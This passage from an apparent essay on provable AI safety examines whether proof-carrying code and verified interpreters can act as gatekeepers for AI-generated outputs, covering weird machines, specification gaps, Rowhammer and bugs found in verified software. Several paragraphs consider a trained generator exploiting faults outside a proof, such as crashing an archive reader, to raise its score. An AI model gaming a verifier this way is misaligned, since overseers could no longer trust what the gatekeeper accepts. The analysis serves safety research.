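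In the array version, no stored number is an address, so flipping a bit can change a password or secret but not where the program looks for records. If the attacker changes the defender's password, the new one is as hard to guess as the old one.

The result is encouraging for gatekeepers because it shows that a designer can limit the damage from a fault nobody foresaw. Its scope is narrow, since the proof doesn't cover an attacker who can flip many bits. But the linked lists lead Dullien himself to think that exploitability begins at much lower complexity than people commonly assume, and that unexploitable programs are the exception when an attacker has enough time to prepare.

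### What a proof leaves undescribed

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to run only proof-carrying code. Vanegue (2014) argues in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* that such code can still contain weird machines. In the original design, the proof establishes that certain conditions hold at certain points in the program, but not that the program does nothing else between those points.

Suppose a proof about a program in the toy language from the first section must establish that cell 1, which controls the valve, holds at most 100 when the program ends. A program that sets the cell to 5,000 and then to 50 has a valid proof, but if the valve follows the cell throughout, it will have opened much too far. This would happen even with a correct interpreter, so the specification is at fault. If the proof rules described only cells 0 to 7, the looping program from the same section would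 also have a valid proof, but the fault would then be in the description of the machine.

Vanegue calls two programs *proof-aliased* if one satisfies a proof exactly when the other does. An ideal system would accept only one program per proof, but then two programs that behave identically would need different proofs, and any harmless improvement to a program would invalidate its proof. He suggests logics that track every use of memory and registers, and cryptographic signatures to confirm that the code is what its author wrote. Signatures would help little against a generator, since it is the author of the code.

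He does not demonstrate a working attack on any real system, so his paper shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they occur. He considers a later design, *foundational* proof-carrying code, more resistant because its rules state which parts of the machine each instruction leaves unchanged. But he says attacks could still exploit incomplete models of memory, the machine and the safety policy. CompCert's missing 16-bit limit was a gap of this kind. Category Labs, which is verifying its blockchain software, likewise warns that a proof about a model can miss faults when the code differs from the model.

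Other gaps concern physical effects. A program's running time can reveal secret data, as in the cache attacks that AutoCAT's agent learned. The documentation for EverParse's description language, Project Everest's *3d*, states that EverParse does not guarantee secret-independence, which limits such leaks. Memory chips can also fail under use. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *What are Weird Machines?* includes a paper that combined Rowhammer with a Windows feature that merges identical blocks of memory, and obtained a powerful weird machine. Dullien's bit-flipping attacker is therefore realistic.

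A restricted format may protect against Rowhammer better than a proof of the interpreter's correctness would. Rowhammer requires very many memory accesses in a short time, and a short program in a language without loops can make only a few. A format that allows loops or very long outputs loses that protection.

### How far these results carry over

Proponents of provable safety can point out that different teams searched CompCert, EverParse, three distributed systems and lean-zip with different methods, and almost all the faults they found lay outside the proofs. Developers also learned from each discovery what to prove next, as when CompCert's author extended the proofs to the front end. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, argues that writing a specification forces developers to name everything their system trusts. It cites a DARPA official, Rob McHenry, who thinks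 formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. The effort that proofs require, long the main objection to them, also seems to be falling. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, and *Pre-QED* (2026) cites an October 2026 Anthropic post whose title claims that language models are making software verification feasible at a much larger scale.

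Sceptics can answer that a generator can still exploit faults that the proof does not cover, such as the one triggered by the 156-byte ZIP file. If crashing the archive reader raises a generator's score, a correct decompressor does not help. Proofs are also only as good as their specifications, and the IronFleet patch shows that even experts can leave out a property that users expect. If AI agents write the specifications too, people may understand those specifications less well than the code they replaced.

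The sceptics' argument is persuasive for complete systems but weaker for a gatekeeper that does very little. Of the 11 bugs in connecting code, five involved communication, three disk operations and three resource limits. A gatekeeper that reads one output from memory and returns a yes or no could avoid most of the first two groups. It would still need limits on time and memory, and whatever carries out the accepted output would still have to interact with outside systems. Browser engines, with millions of lines of code and many features, are therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to the risk in a small format, and distributed systems may be too.

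The null results also have to be discounted, because they apply only to a generator that writes the same kinds of files as the fuzzers, and because these tools could not detect wrong answers, which a trained generator would also benefit from. Within those limits, 105.8 million clean runs put the chance of a memory error in lean-zip's own code below about 1 in 35 million per run. By the selection formula, that would keep the faulty share of accepted outputs under 1% on any task that a generator solves at least once in about 350,000 tries.

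Stronger searchers can also find bugs where earlier searches found none, as they did in Lean's kernel. That kernel had no correctness proof, so its bugs do not show that CompCert's verified stages would fail too. However, Csmith generated its programs without reading CompCert's code or learning from earlier attempts, and current models can do both.

In all of these studies, the researchers were deliberately trying to break the software, and Fonseca and colleagues also showed how a client could use a fault they found. None of the teams trained a generator on an ordinary task with a verified interpreter running its output, so their results don't show whether a generator would use a fault without being directed to. By the selection argument, the risk would be greatest on tasks that the generator can hardly ever solve without using a fault.
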